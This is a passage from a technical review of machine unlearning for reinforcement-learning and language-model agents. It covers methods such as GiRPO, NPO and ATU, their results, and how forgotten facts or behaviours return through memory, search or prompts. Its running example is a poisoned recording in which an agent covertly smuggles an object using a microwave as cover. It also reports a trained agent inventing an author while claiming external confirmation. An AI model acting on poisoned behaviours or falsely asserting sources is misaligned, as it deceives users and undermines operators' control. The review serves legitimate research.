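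High error on the unwanted examples can be a misleading sign of unlearning. Li and colleagues report a Diffusion Policy whose loss on the removed demonstrations rose by 32 times the amount needed to match a retrained policy, while its actions did not change. Their redirect edit works only where there are correct actions to copy. In one setting, only 3.65 percent of the data had suitable overlap between good and bad demonstrations, below their 5 percent minimum.

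*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses faults that recur across many runs. Its method is meant to remove the knowledge behind these faults from the weights while preserving the representations that successful runs need. Unlike a runtime guard, this correction is part of every copy of the model.

### A separate network for each task

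Removal is much easier if the operator plans for it before training. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose household robot learns to help with medical treatment. After recovering, the patient expects a visit from a friend and wants the robot to show no sign of what it learned.

In one method, the user says in advance whether the robot should learn a task permanently or temporarily. For a temporary task, the system copies the main network and trains only the copy. To forget the task, it deletes the copy and the examples stored with it. This is exact unlearning because the main network never trained on the task. If the user decides to keep the task instead, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs, and exact unlearning is no longer possible.

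To avoid catastrophic forgetting, the main network rehearses stored examples of earlier tasks whenever it learns a new one. The guarantee holds only if these examples exclude temporary tasks, which would otherwise influence the main network. The description of merging mentions only tasks the system has permission to keep, but the published pseudocode rehearses every task not yet forgotten, including temporary ones, so an implementation that followed it literally would lose the guarantee.

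Liu and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, not on policies. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, they measured how much the outputs for a forgotten task differed from those of networks that had never learned it. The average distance was 0.21, about the same as the 0.22 between two networks that had never learned the task. When they trained one shared network on all the tasks and then tried to make it forget one, the distance was 0.70, compared with 0.31 between networks that had never learned the task.

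Isolation reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks from 66.7 to 63.9 percent, partly because merging a copy back loses some of what it learned. Temporary tasks benefit from what the main network has already learned, and accuracy fell to 61.5 percent when the copies started from random weights instead. But the main network learns nothing from a temporary task until the user decides to keep it. For example, a robot that learned to open medicine bottles during the treatment couldn't use that skill on jam jars.

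The method also stores a full network for every temporary task. At two bytes per weight, a network the size of OpenVLA takes up 14 gigabytes. A separate adapter for each task would take far less space and could be deleted just as cleanly, provided the shared weights stay frozen.

With a control agent, the operator has to separate a task's recorded runs as well as its weights. If a cart learns to fetch from the cold store with a separate network but those runs go into a shared buffer, the main network still trains on them. Isolation doesn't help with a habit like driving past the scanner, because the operator would have had to predict the habit before it formed.

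## Removing an action sequence from a language-model agent

An operator who couldn't predict an agent's unwanted behavior may still have a recording of it. Shi and Wang's method, Group-injected Relative Policy Optimization (GiRPO), uses such recordings to train a language-model agent to stop repeating a recorded sequence of actions while still completing the task.

### What changes from a control agent

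A simulated robot's state is a list of numbers. A language-model agent chooses its next action from a text that contains the task and everything that has happened so far:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. Two runs that reach the same desk by different routes have different histories. Lowering the probability of an action after one history affects the other only as far as the network generalizes.

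The agent's output is text too. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent writes a short piece of reasoning $z$ before it names an action. The probability of the action is therefore a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h, z).$$

If an update makes one recorded piece of reasoning less likely, the agent may still take the same action for reasons it words differently.

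Rewards for language-model agents are sparse. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the agent has up to 50 steps and receives 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. Training has to use a single reward at the end to evaluate all the decisions before it, a problem that *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) and other work call credit assignment.

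Many of these agents also have no critic. Decremental reinforcement learning and TrajDeleter both work by lowering Q-values, so neither applies directly to an agent that never learned any.

Finally, retraining without the forget set would normally mean repeating the reinforcement learning from the pretrained model, so whatever that model could already do would remain. *SEED* (2026), which introduces a training method for such agents, reports that Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, completed 21.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks before any reinforcement learning, 75.0 percent after GRPO and 91.8 percent after SEED. The pretrained model's ability varies by task. On Clean tasks, in which the agent washes an object and puts it somewhere, success rose from 6.2 to 100 percent with SEED, so reinforcement learning supplied most of the skill.

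### GRPO and its blind spot

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems without a critic. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, which earn rewards $r^1, \dots, r^G$. The advantage of attempt $l$ is

$$\hat A^l = \frac{r^l - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the attempt gets this same advantage. Training then maximizes the average of

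$$\min\big(\rho\, \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The clipping removes the incentive to move that probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction before the model makes new attempts. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model.

Suppose a household agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, with a reward of 10 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. If one of the successful attempts included running the microwave as cover for smuggling, that step also gets +0.58. If all eight attempts succeed, all the advantages are 0 and nothing discourages the microwave step.

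*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) identifies this failure to distinguish between steps as a weakness of group-based training. Its method also compares the actions an agent takes in the same state across different attempts. The paper reports gains over GRPO of more than 12 percent on ALFWorld and more than 9 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### How GiRPO injects a recording

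GiRPO adds the unwanted recording to the group as if the agent had just produced it. It does this only for *target tasks*, the ones that have a recording to forget. Any real attempt with exactly the same actions is discarded, and the injected recording gets a reward below the worst of the remaining attempts:

$$r^f = \min_l r^l - \delta, \qquad \delta > 0.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the real attempts alone. The recording's advantage is

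$$\hat A^f = \max\left(\frac{r^f - \mu}{\sigma + \eta},\ -\lambda\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and $-\lambda$ is a floor on the negative advantage.

Shi and Wang give an example in which four real attempts all earn 10 and the recording gets 9.9. If plain GRPO treated all five alike, the mean would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04. The real attempts would each get

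$$\frac{10 - 9.98}{0.04} = +0.5,$$

and the recording would get $(9.9 - 9.98)/0.04 = -2.0$. Under GiRPO, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0, so the real attempts get 0. The recording's advantage would be $-0.1/\eta$, or −100,000 if $\eta$ is one millionth, but the floor raises it to −0.1. (The example sets both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, but the result comes from $\lambda$.)

They call the +0.5 spurious because it carries no information about which attempt was better. It does little obvious harm here, since it reinforces four successful alternatives to the recording. The case for separate statistics is stronger when every attempt fails, because plain GRPO gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.1 the same advantages and so reinforces the four failed attempts.

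Shi and Wang also prove that the real attempts left after the discarding step keep the advantages that ordinary GRPO would compute from those attempts alone. In the earlier group of eight, suppose three of the six successes copied the recording. Three successes and two failures remain, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so each remaining success gets an advantage of +0.82 instead of +0.58. Discarding copies therefore contributes to forgetting by favoring other ways of completing the task. If every attempt copies the recording, no rewards remain and the formulas are undefined.

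The floor largely determines the signal's strength. With $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the recordings' advantages averaged −0.995, almost exactly the floor. Shi and Wang consider the floor necessary because the advantage otherwise grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches 0. By their description, though, training without the floor still worked with penalties up to 10, and success collapsed only when $\delta$ reached 100. The floor is a sensible precaution, but their experiments don't show that it is necessary at ordinary settings.

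### A bounded form of gradient ascent

*Gradient ascent*, the crude removal method that reverses the sign of the training loss, is closer to GiRPO than the two names suggest. At the start of an update the ratio $\rho$ is 1. When the floor applies, the injected recording moves the weights in the direction

$$-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{T}|\,|\tau^f|} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^f_t \mid h^f_t),$$

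where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of runs in the group and $|\tau^f|$ the length of the recording. This is gradient ascent on the recording, with a small weight.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why gradient ascent tends to wreck a language model. Its gradient doesn't shrink once the unwanted response has become unlikely, so training keeps pushing until the model produces gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, minimizes

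$$\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

over unwanted responses $y$ to prompts $x$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Differentiating this gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2u^\beta}{1 + u^\beta}, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

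At first, $u = 1$ and $w = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ falls to 0.02 once the response is a hundred times less likely than before. NPO is a variant of *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO also needs a preferred response, which it trains the model to favor over the unwanted one.

GiRPO's floor limits each update but not their sum, and the operator injects the recording again whenever the task comes up, even if the agent has stopped repeating it. In ordinary GRPO, a sequence the agent no longer produces disappears from the group, so training stops penalizing it. Zaradoukas and colleagues use ordinary GRPO, scoring only answers that the model itself produces. Injection can suppress a sequence too rare to appear in a small group, but the operator has to decide when to stop.

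Two other parts of GiRPO help preserve the agent's other abilities. Real attempts still earn the normal reward on all tasks, and a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the original model on tasks with no recording to forget.

Shi and Wang attribute GiRPO's advantage to something else. They argue that it suppresses the whole sequence jointly, whereas text-based methods break a trajectory into separate pairs of prompt and response and lose the links between steps. The formulas show less of a difference. In their gradient-ascent baseline, each prompt contains the history up to that step, and the log-probability of the agent's choices over a whole recording is itself a sum over steps:

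$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a^f_t \mid h^f_t).$$

Gradient ascent on the pairs lowers the same terms as GiRPO does, so GiRPO's advantage more likely comes from letting the agent practice the target tasks and rewarding it for finding another way to complete them.

### Results on household tasks

The ALFWorld experiments used 3,553 tasks of six types and a Qwen2.5-3B agent already trained with SEED. In one setting, Shi and Wang targeted every task of a single type, such as all 650 Clean tasks, and in the other, 100 tasks drawn at random from all six types.

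Shi and Wang ran each task five times after unlearning and measured the success rate and the share of exact matches with the recording. For a third measure, judged similarity, the language model GPT-4o-mini compared the strategies of two runs, giving some credit for similar searches and similar orders of actions. They also measured exact matches and judged similarity on fresh runs of the original agent, to allow for natural variability between its runs.

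The results for the Clean tasks were:

| Agent | Success, Clean | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 19.9% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| GRPO on other types | 92.2% | 23.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| NPO plus GRPO on other types | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
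| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

GiRPO nearly eliminated exact matches but lowered success by 3.1 points. Gradient ascent and NPO eliminated exact matches by making the agent unable to do the tasks.

NPO failed here even though Zhang and colleagues designed it to prevent collapse and used it to remove half of a set of 200 invented author biographies with reasonable results. The retained data for gradient ascent and NPO came only from the other task types, so nothing in their training maintained the ability to clean things. When Shi and Wang gave NPO alternative runs of the Clean tasks as retained data, success on Clean was 87.9 percent and exact matches fell to 12.0 percent. But success on Cool tasks dropped from 83.7 to 63.6 percent, presumably because this version had no retained data from Cool tasks.

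In the mixed setting, the retained data included other tasks of every type, and NPO kept a success rate of 75.1 percent on the target tasks. It also reduced exact matches from 19.0 to 3.8 percent. GiRPO reduced them less, to 6.7 percent, but raised success from 82.0 to 87.0 percent. Gradient ascent barely changed the agent. These results also indicate that the collapse to about 1 percent comes from forgetting recordings of an entire task type without practicing that type, rather than from a general property of these losses.

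None of the baselines combined a forgetting loss with rewarded practice on the target tasks. A baseline using NPO on the recordings and GRPO on all the tasks would have been the closest comparison to GiRPO, and would have shown whether injection adds anything.

### Results on shopping tasks

In WebShop, an agent searches for a product that fits a description and buys it. Shi and Wang used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, trained with the method from *SkillRL* (2026), which combines GRPO with a library of skills. They targeted 100 of 1,000 tasks.

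| | Original | GRPO on other tasks | NPO plus GRPO | GiRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, target tasks | 68.1% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Exact match | 19.4% | 15.5% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Judged similarity | 86.5% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 79.5% |
| Success, other tasks | 63.6% | 67.3% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

GiRPO increased success on the target tasks by 8.1 points while removing most exact matches. Forgetting probably didn't cause the improvement, because the original agent still failed about a third of the tasks and GiRPO gave it more reinforcement learning on all of them. An agent given the same extra training but no injected recordings might have improved as much or more, so the effect of unlearning itself on success remains unknown.

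Shi and Wang also varied the weight on retained data for gradient ascent and NPO. A higher weight preserved more success but weakened forgetting, and no setting achieved both.

### Exact matches also fall without unlearning

The GRPO baseline had no forgetting signal and never trained on the target tasks, yet it reduced exact matches in every setting:

| Target tasks | Original | After GRPO on other tasks | After GiRPO | Share of GiRPO's reduction that GRPO also achieved |
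|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 33.9% | 23.4% | 1.4% | 32% |
| Heat | 26.6% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 57% |
| Cool | 19.7% | 13.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Mixed | 19.0% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 57% |
| WebShop | 19.4% | 15.5% | 3.9% | 25% |

Shi and Wang conclude that standard policy optimization has no intrinsic forgetting effect, but by their own measure it accounts for a quarter to more than half of the reduction in exact matches. Any further training slightly changes the agent's habits, and one different step breaks an exact match. On the Clean tasks, exact matches fell by 10.5 points after GRPO while judged similarity stayed at 83.0 percent, which suggests that the agent kept its strategy and varied the details.

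GiRPO's reduction beyond GRPO is still substantial, at 22 points on Clean, and judged similarity also fell. It is hard to determine how far similarity should have fallen, because two independent solutions to a Clean task will look alike. Any successful run has to find the object, take it, wash it and put it in the right place. A sensible target would be the similarity between successful runs of two separately trained agents, rather than the 13 percent after gradient ascent, which left an agent that hardly completed any tasks.

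### A detour counts as forgetting

Shi and Wang show two runs of a task in which the agent must put an alarm clock on a desk. The runs' labels conflict, but the accompanying text and a sample of the forget data indicate that the shorter run is the recording. In it, the agent goes to the dresser, takes the clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. In the longer run, which apparently took place after unlearning, the agent goes to a drawer, opens it, finds nothing, and then performs all four recorded actions in the same order.

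This is the loophole in the exact-match test described earlier, and here it appears in an actual run.

The training objective allows this outcome. For the agent to repeat a recording exactly, it has to make every recorded choice in turn, so the probability of a match is a product:

$$\Pr[\text{match}] = \prod_t \pi(a^f_t \mid h^f_t).$$

Suppose a recording has four steps and the agent makes each recorded choice with probability 0.763, which gives a match rate of 33.9 percent. Reducing the first probability to 0.032 and leaving the other three unchanged lowers the match rate to 1.4 percent, GiRPO's result on Clean. Once the agent has looked in a drawer, its history differs from every history in the recording, so training against the later recorded steps affects its choices from then on only through generalization.

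The rewards can even reinforce the harmful part. GiRPO discards real attempts only if they match the recording in every action. An attempt that opens a drawer and then hides the object behind a running microwave doesn't match, so it earns the full reward of 10 for completing the task. The detour doesn't lower the usual reward, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

An operator who can recognize the harmful step could fix this by lowering the reward of any real attempt that contains it. The injected recording would then provide a negative example from the start, and the lowered reward would penalize variations on it. Comparing actions taken in the same state could also focus the penalty on the harmful step instead of spreading it over the whole run. But *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* warns that two states with the same summary can leave different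 problems to solve, so this comparison could also penalize legitimate uses of the microwave.

A simple test for a detour would be to count how often the recorded actions appear in the right order with other actions in between, or how often a designated harmful action appears at all. Shi and Wang could make both counts from the runs they already collected.

### Successful, failed and poisoned recordings

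Of the 650 Clean recordings, 595 completed the task and 55 did not. In five runs after GiRPO, the agent repeated none of the failed recordings and an average of 9 successful ones. Shi and Wang infer that successful sequences are harder to unlearn because training has rewarded them. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the original agent repeated each kind, so the failed sequences may have been rare from the start.

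They also report that success fell from 100 to 92.9 percent on the tasks with successful recordings and rose from 0 to 40 percent on the others. Much of this change may be a selection effect, because sorting tasks by the outcome of one run guarantees starting values of 100 and 0 percent. In fresh runs, the original agent would also fail some tasks it had completed and complete some it had failed. Measuring the effect of unlearning would require running the original agent again on both groups.

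Shi and Wang say success fell because the recording was the only successful path the agent had learned for those tasks, but their figures contradict this as a general explanation. The original agent succeeded in 91.5 percent of runs and matched the recording in 33.9 percent, so at least 57.6 percent of its runs succeeded with a different sequence.

The 595 successful recordings make up 91.5 percent of the total, which matches the original agent's success rate, so the recordings are probably ordinary, harmless runs by that agent. The paper motivates GiRPO with a poisoned recording, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained on poisoned data can forget it. It also doesn't compare GiRPO with retraining an agent without the recordings, though that comparison would mean little if the original agent produced them after its training.

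Shi and Wang argue that changing the weights is more durable than placing a guard around the agent. They show that it works better than a prompt listing the recorded actions to avoid, since the prompt lowered exact matches on Clean only to 29.4 percent. But they leave recovery through fine-tuning and membership inference for trajectories to future work.

Further training could plausibly restore some sequences. At a match rate of 1.4 percent, about 11 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain the recorded sequence. Under ordinary GRPO, the sequence gets an advantage of zero if all eight attempts succeed. If it succeeds and the other seven attempts fail, its advantage is +2.65, which strongly pushes the agent back toward the old behavior. The risk is therefore greatest in tasks where the agent has found no reliable alternative.

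### Comparison with the methods for control agents

The closest counterpart among the earlier methods is TrajDeleter, which also works from recorded trajectories. Written side by side, with the floor in effect and leaving out the averaging over the group, the forgetting updates are

$$\text{TrajDeleter:}\quad -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_f,\ a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

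$$\text{GiRPO:}\quad -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(h,a) \sim D_f}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid h)\big].$$

TrajDeleter's update takes an action from the current policy and uses the critic's advantage $A$ to determine whether to make it more or less likely, so the agent learns to prefer worse actions in the forgotten states. GiRPO takes the action from the recording and makes it less likely, whether it was good or bad. The difference matters most when the recording shows a failure, because GiRPO steers the agent away from that failure, while TrajDeleter makes the agent's decisions in those states even worse.

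| | Decremental reinforcement learning | TrajDeleter | GiRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forgetting term lowers | Value estimates in the unwanted environment | Value of the agent's actions in forgotten states | Probability of the recorded actions |
| What protects other behavior | Old value estimates in a sample of other states | High value on retained data, then a match with the old critic | Reward for success on all tasks, and a KL penalty on tasks without recordings |
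| What the operator needs | Value network and samples from the environment | Value network and logs | Recordings, a reward and new attempts at the tasks |

GiRPO's KL penalty starts at zero, like the protective term in decremental reinforcement learning. But GiRPO's task rewards can influence training from the first update if some attempts succeed and others fail.

All three methods also keep the new agent's value estimates or output probabilities close to the old agent's. This preserves useful skills, but it can also preserve whatever the old agent learned from the forgotten data and applies elsewhere. For example, if a poisoned recording has taught a household agent to run the microwave in other tasks, GiRPO's KL penalty on those tasks discourages the agent from changing that behavior.

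GiRPO makes new attempts at every target task instead of using a critic, which limits where an operator can use it. A shop can run these attempts in a simulated store, but a hospital can't try out treatments on its patients.

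## Forgetting in agents that have tools and memory

GiRPO changes a language-model agent's weights, but the agent's next action also depends on text that the surrounding software adds to its prompt. This text can include the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and retrieved documents. With $c_t$ for the added text, the agent chooses

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, c_t).$$

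Unlearning changes $\theta$ and leaves $c_t$ as it was. Suppose an operator has trained a household agent to stop running the microwave as cover for smuggling out a hidden object. Let $p$ be the probability of the microwave step, and suppose that weights and added text contribute separately to its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_\theta + e(c_t).$$

If unlearning lowers $b_\theta$ from 2 to −4, $p$ falls from 88 to 2 percent. A note in the prompt that adds 5 raises $p$ to 73 percent. Lowering $b_\theta$ to −10 would keep $p$ low despite the note, but the agent would then also ignore a recipe that calls for the microwave.

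### One request, four routes

A user now asks this agent to put the alarm clock on the desk, the task in the poisoned recording.

After an earlier run, the agent may have saved a note that the microwave step worked. Its *memory* system finds this note when a new request resembles it and adds it to the prompt. If the operator has deleted the note, a *retrieved document* can have the same effect, such as a list of household procedures that somebody compiled from the agent's old logs. The software sends each *tool description* with every request, so if the microwave's entry recommends it for covering noise, the agent gets the idea again each time. Finally, an agent that gets stuck may *search* the web and find a published copy of the recording.

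After repeating the behavior, the agent may save a new note about it, and the operator may later train on the new run. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop between memory and weights *backflow*.

### Facts that return through search

Most of the evidence concerns facts, which are easier to score than behavior. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four standard methods to make Qwen3-4B forget facts about 100 public figures, then gave it web search, Wikipedia and a local database. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer appears in the response, so lower scores mean more forgetting. ATU, their remedy, is a second round of training.

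| Unlearning method | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after ATU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 74.6 | not tested |
| Reversed loss | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Training to refuse | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than the original model had without them. The NPO model scored 45.8 in the same agent software with its tools switched off, so the software itself did not cause the increase. On the larger Qwen3-8B, NPO lowered the score from 58.2 to 28.3 without tools, but with tools the unlearned model scored 86.0 and the original 86.7.

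The tools did not always supply the missing fact. One question described Stephen King's stories and asked where "he" was born. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it ran a search, reported that it had found no birthplace, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, from "general knowledge". The fact was evidently still in the weights, and a failed search was enough for the model to recall it, so blocking web pages about King would not have prevented this answer.

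Whether recovery through search counts as failed unlearning depends on how unlearning is defined. A model retrained without any text about King could still look up his birthplace, so a correct answer isn't a failure under the retraining standard. Chen and colleagues aim for something stricter. They consider a provider that has removed a copyrighted book from a model and must keep the model from reproducing the book, even though the provider can't control which tools its customers attach. They accept that an agent may sometimes legitimately retrieve a fact and cite its source.

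### Training an agent not to disclose what it finds

ATU trains the unlearned model further with GRPO, giving it access to simulated tools. The model makes four attempts at each question, and a second language model scores each complete attempt. For a forgotten fact, a refusal earns +1, searching for the fact without finding it earns −0.5, and disclosing it in the answer earns −2. The model also practices on facts it should keep and on 80 tasks with unrelated tools, such as a calendar. On these, correct answers earn a reward and needless refusals earn a penalty, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

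This training lowered the NPO agent's score from 68.6 to 47.5. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the score fell from 29.8 to 15.8, while the score for book knowledge the model was meant to keep hardly changed, from 56.7 to 55.1. Reinforcement learning did better than two simpler kinds of training from the same starting point. Imitating fixed refusals lowered the score of 68.6 only to 59.9, and DPO on good and bad attempts lowered it to 58.1. However, ATU reduced knowledge about related people more, from 60.6 to 55.8.

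After ATU, the agent still used a tool for 63.6 percent of the questions about forgotten facts, down from 76.6 percent. Much of the improvement therefore comes from what the agent does with the results. This makes it vulnerable to a user who insists on retrieval. An instruction to retrieve evidence before answering raised its score from 47.5 to 59.6, and raised the score of the agent without ATU to 89.9.

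An agent can also get a low score by inventing answers. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the trained agent named Ramsey Campbell instead of H. P. Lovecraft and claimed that "external knowledge" confirmed it, which the measure counts as forgetting. The scoring rules penalize invented answers only for facts the model should keep, so training does little to discourage false statements about facts it should forget.

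### Does memory restore what the weights lost?

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory and search separately. It used 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, whom a model can know only from the researchers' training data. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each had to forget ten of these authors. The table gives Qwen's word overlap with the correct answers, first for the forgotten authors and then for the rest. Gradient difference combines a reversed loss on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimization replaces that ordinary training with a penalty for changing the model's outputs.

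| Method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Of the methods compared, KL minimization appeared to cause the most forgetting when the researchers tested the model alone, but the least when the model had both memory and search. Anyone who chose a method based on the model-only results would have picked the worst one for the complete agent.

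Across both models, memory raised the score on forgotten authors in five of six cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed, but their account of the experiment leaves this in doubt. In their overview diagram, the memory store and the search profiles contain no record of the forgotten authors, but they describe the search index as including all 200 authors. If the diagram is right, the memory system can't have supplied the facts, and the higher scores may come from stored examples that show the model how answers are usually worded. A reference agent built only from retained data would help to settle this. The benchmark is supposed to include one, but Lin and colleagues report no scores for it.

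Search lowered the scores for both forgotten and retained authors, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. This probably reflects damaged tool use. With search, the Qwen models gave empty answers to 24 to 58 percent of the questions, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a working search tool would recover.

### Clearing memory and weights together

Wang and colleagues' method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, starts with the agent's memory. It keeps a graph linking each stored record to the summaries, reflections and other notes the agent derived from it. When a deletion request arrives, the software blocks the record from retrieval, then follows the links and removes notes that depend only on that record. It keeps notes that also draw on other records and marks affected ones as outdated.

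Notes that draw on more than one record are the difficult part. A summary of two patients' visits may still contain the first patient's diagnosis after her own record is deleted, but deleting the summary loses information about the second patient. The paper's formal definition requires removing every note that depends on a deleted record, whereas the procedure it describes keeps notes that also depend on other records. A privacy request seems to require rewriting the summary from the remaining record instead.

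The weight update comes second, so that the model doesn't train on prompts that still contain the deleted material. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_r}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda T^2\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $p_0$ is the output of an untrained network with random weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting and $T$ smooths both distributions. The second term makes the model uncertain about forgotten questions. It can't fall below zero, so unlike a reversed loss it has a natural stopping point.

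Wang and colleagues tested this on an eight-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. For 100 forgotten questions from MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, the results were:

| Change | Accuracy, forgotten questions | Accuracy, test questions | Membership attack (0.5 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
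| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Accuracy on the forgotten questions fell by 16.3 points when the researchers both updated the weights and cleared the memory. The weight update alone lowered it by 15.0 points, and the other 1.3 points are about as much as results varied between runs. Backflow was therefore small by this measure, although the membership attack became weaker when the researchers made both changes. The memory deletion itself worked. In a separate test, the agent's memory searches found the target entries every time before deletion and never afterward.

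An accuracy of 73 percent is also hard to reconcile with the retraining standard, because a model that had never seen the 100 questions should do about as well on them as on the test questions. The membership attack does not detect this difference in accuracy between the two sets of questions.

The paper reports that the method matches a memory rebuilt from retained data after the removal of 100 questions from another exam set, MedMCQA. This comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the method's figures are identical, to the last digit, to those reported elsewhere for 1,000 removed questions.

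### Forgetting how to use a tool

An operator may want an agent to forget a tool rather than a fact. Chen and colleagues cite a method for this, ToolDelete, by Cheng and Amiri (2025). The obvious training data would be recorded calls to the unwanted tool as the forget set, and calls to other tools and ordinary text as the retain set. Training on the retain set matters because calls to different tools have much in common, so an agent trained only to forget one tool could lose the ability to write valid calls to any tool.

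That shared skill also limits what tool unlearning can achieve. A prompt normally gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and a capable model can use a tool from this description alone. In testing ATU, Chen and colleagues made up 40 tasks with four new kinds of tool, including an airline-booking system and a spreadsheet editor. Qwen3-4B solved 80 percent of them before they had trained it. An agent that has forgotten a tool could therefore probably use it again as soon as a customer lists it in the prompt. It might also reach the same result another way, for instance by sending an email from the command line after losing its email tool. An operator who controls access to the tool can prevent direct calls more reliably by revoking the agent's permission to use it.

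### Forgetting by instruction

Many operators rent a model and can't change its weights. *Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers them a method that deletes the relevant entries from the agent's memory and then instructs the agent to avoid the forgotten behavior. A small language model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, writes this detailed instruction from the operator's request. To train it, the researchers had it write several instructions, tried each on the agent, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to favor those that worked. Some of the researchers were also on the team that introduced environment unlearning for control agents.

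The instructions cover three kinds of target. To forget a state, the agent must avoid a place or object. To forget a trajectory, it may visit the same places but not in the recorded order. To forget an environment, it must deliberately perform badly there, as in the work on control agents.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B. In a grid world, the GPT agent needed 57.4 steps in a forgotten environment, up from 20.5, while its step counts in other environments stayed about the same. In ALFWorld, all three agents avoided every forgotten sequence of actions, and their success rate on other tasks fell by about three percentage points.

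For these figures, the agents had up to five attempts. On a forgotten category of questions about time, the Claude agent complied on the first attempt in 67 percent of cases. A deployed system would need to detect a failed attempt before acting on it, since a later success doesn't undo an action or retract an answer. The models also misjudged where the instruction applied. After an instruction to forget heating tasks, Claude still heated a mug when the task was to put a hot one in a cabinet, while GPT refused to put things in a microwave even when the task involved no heating.

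Ye and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the agent's behavior becomes indistinguishable from that of an agent that never saw the forgotten material. But their training selects instructions that produce the requested avoidance or poor performance, so better training makes the agent more obedient without removing what it knows. An instruction to avoid a private address also has to name or describe it, so the prompt contains the information the owner wanted gone. Ye and colleagues also warn that an adversary might read the agent's prompt history.

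### Weights, prompts and deleted records

The studies differ in what they remove and where:

| Study | What is forgotten | Where the change is made | Measure of success | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
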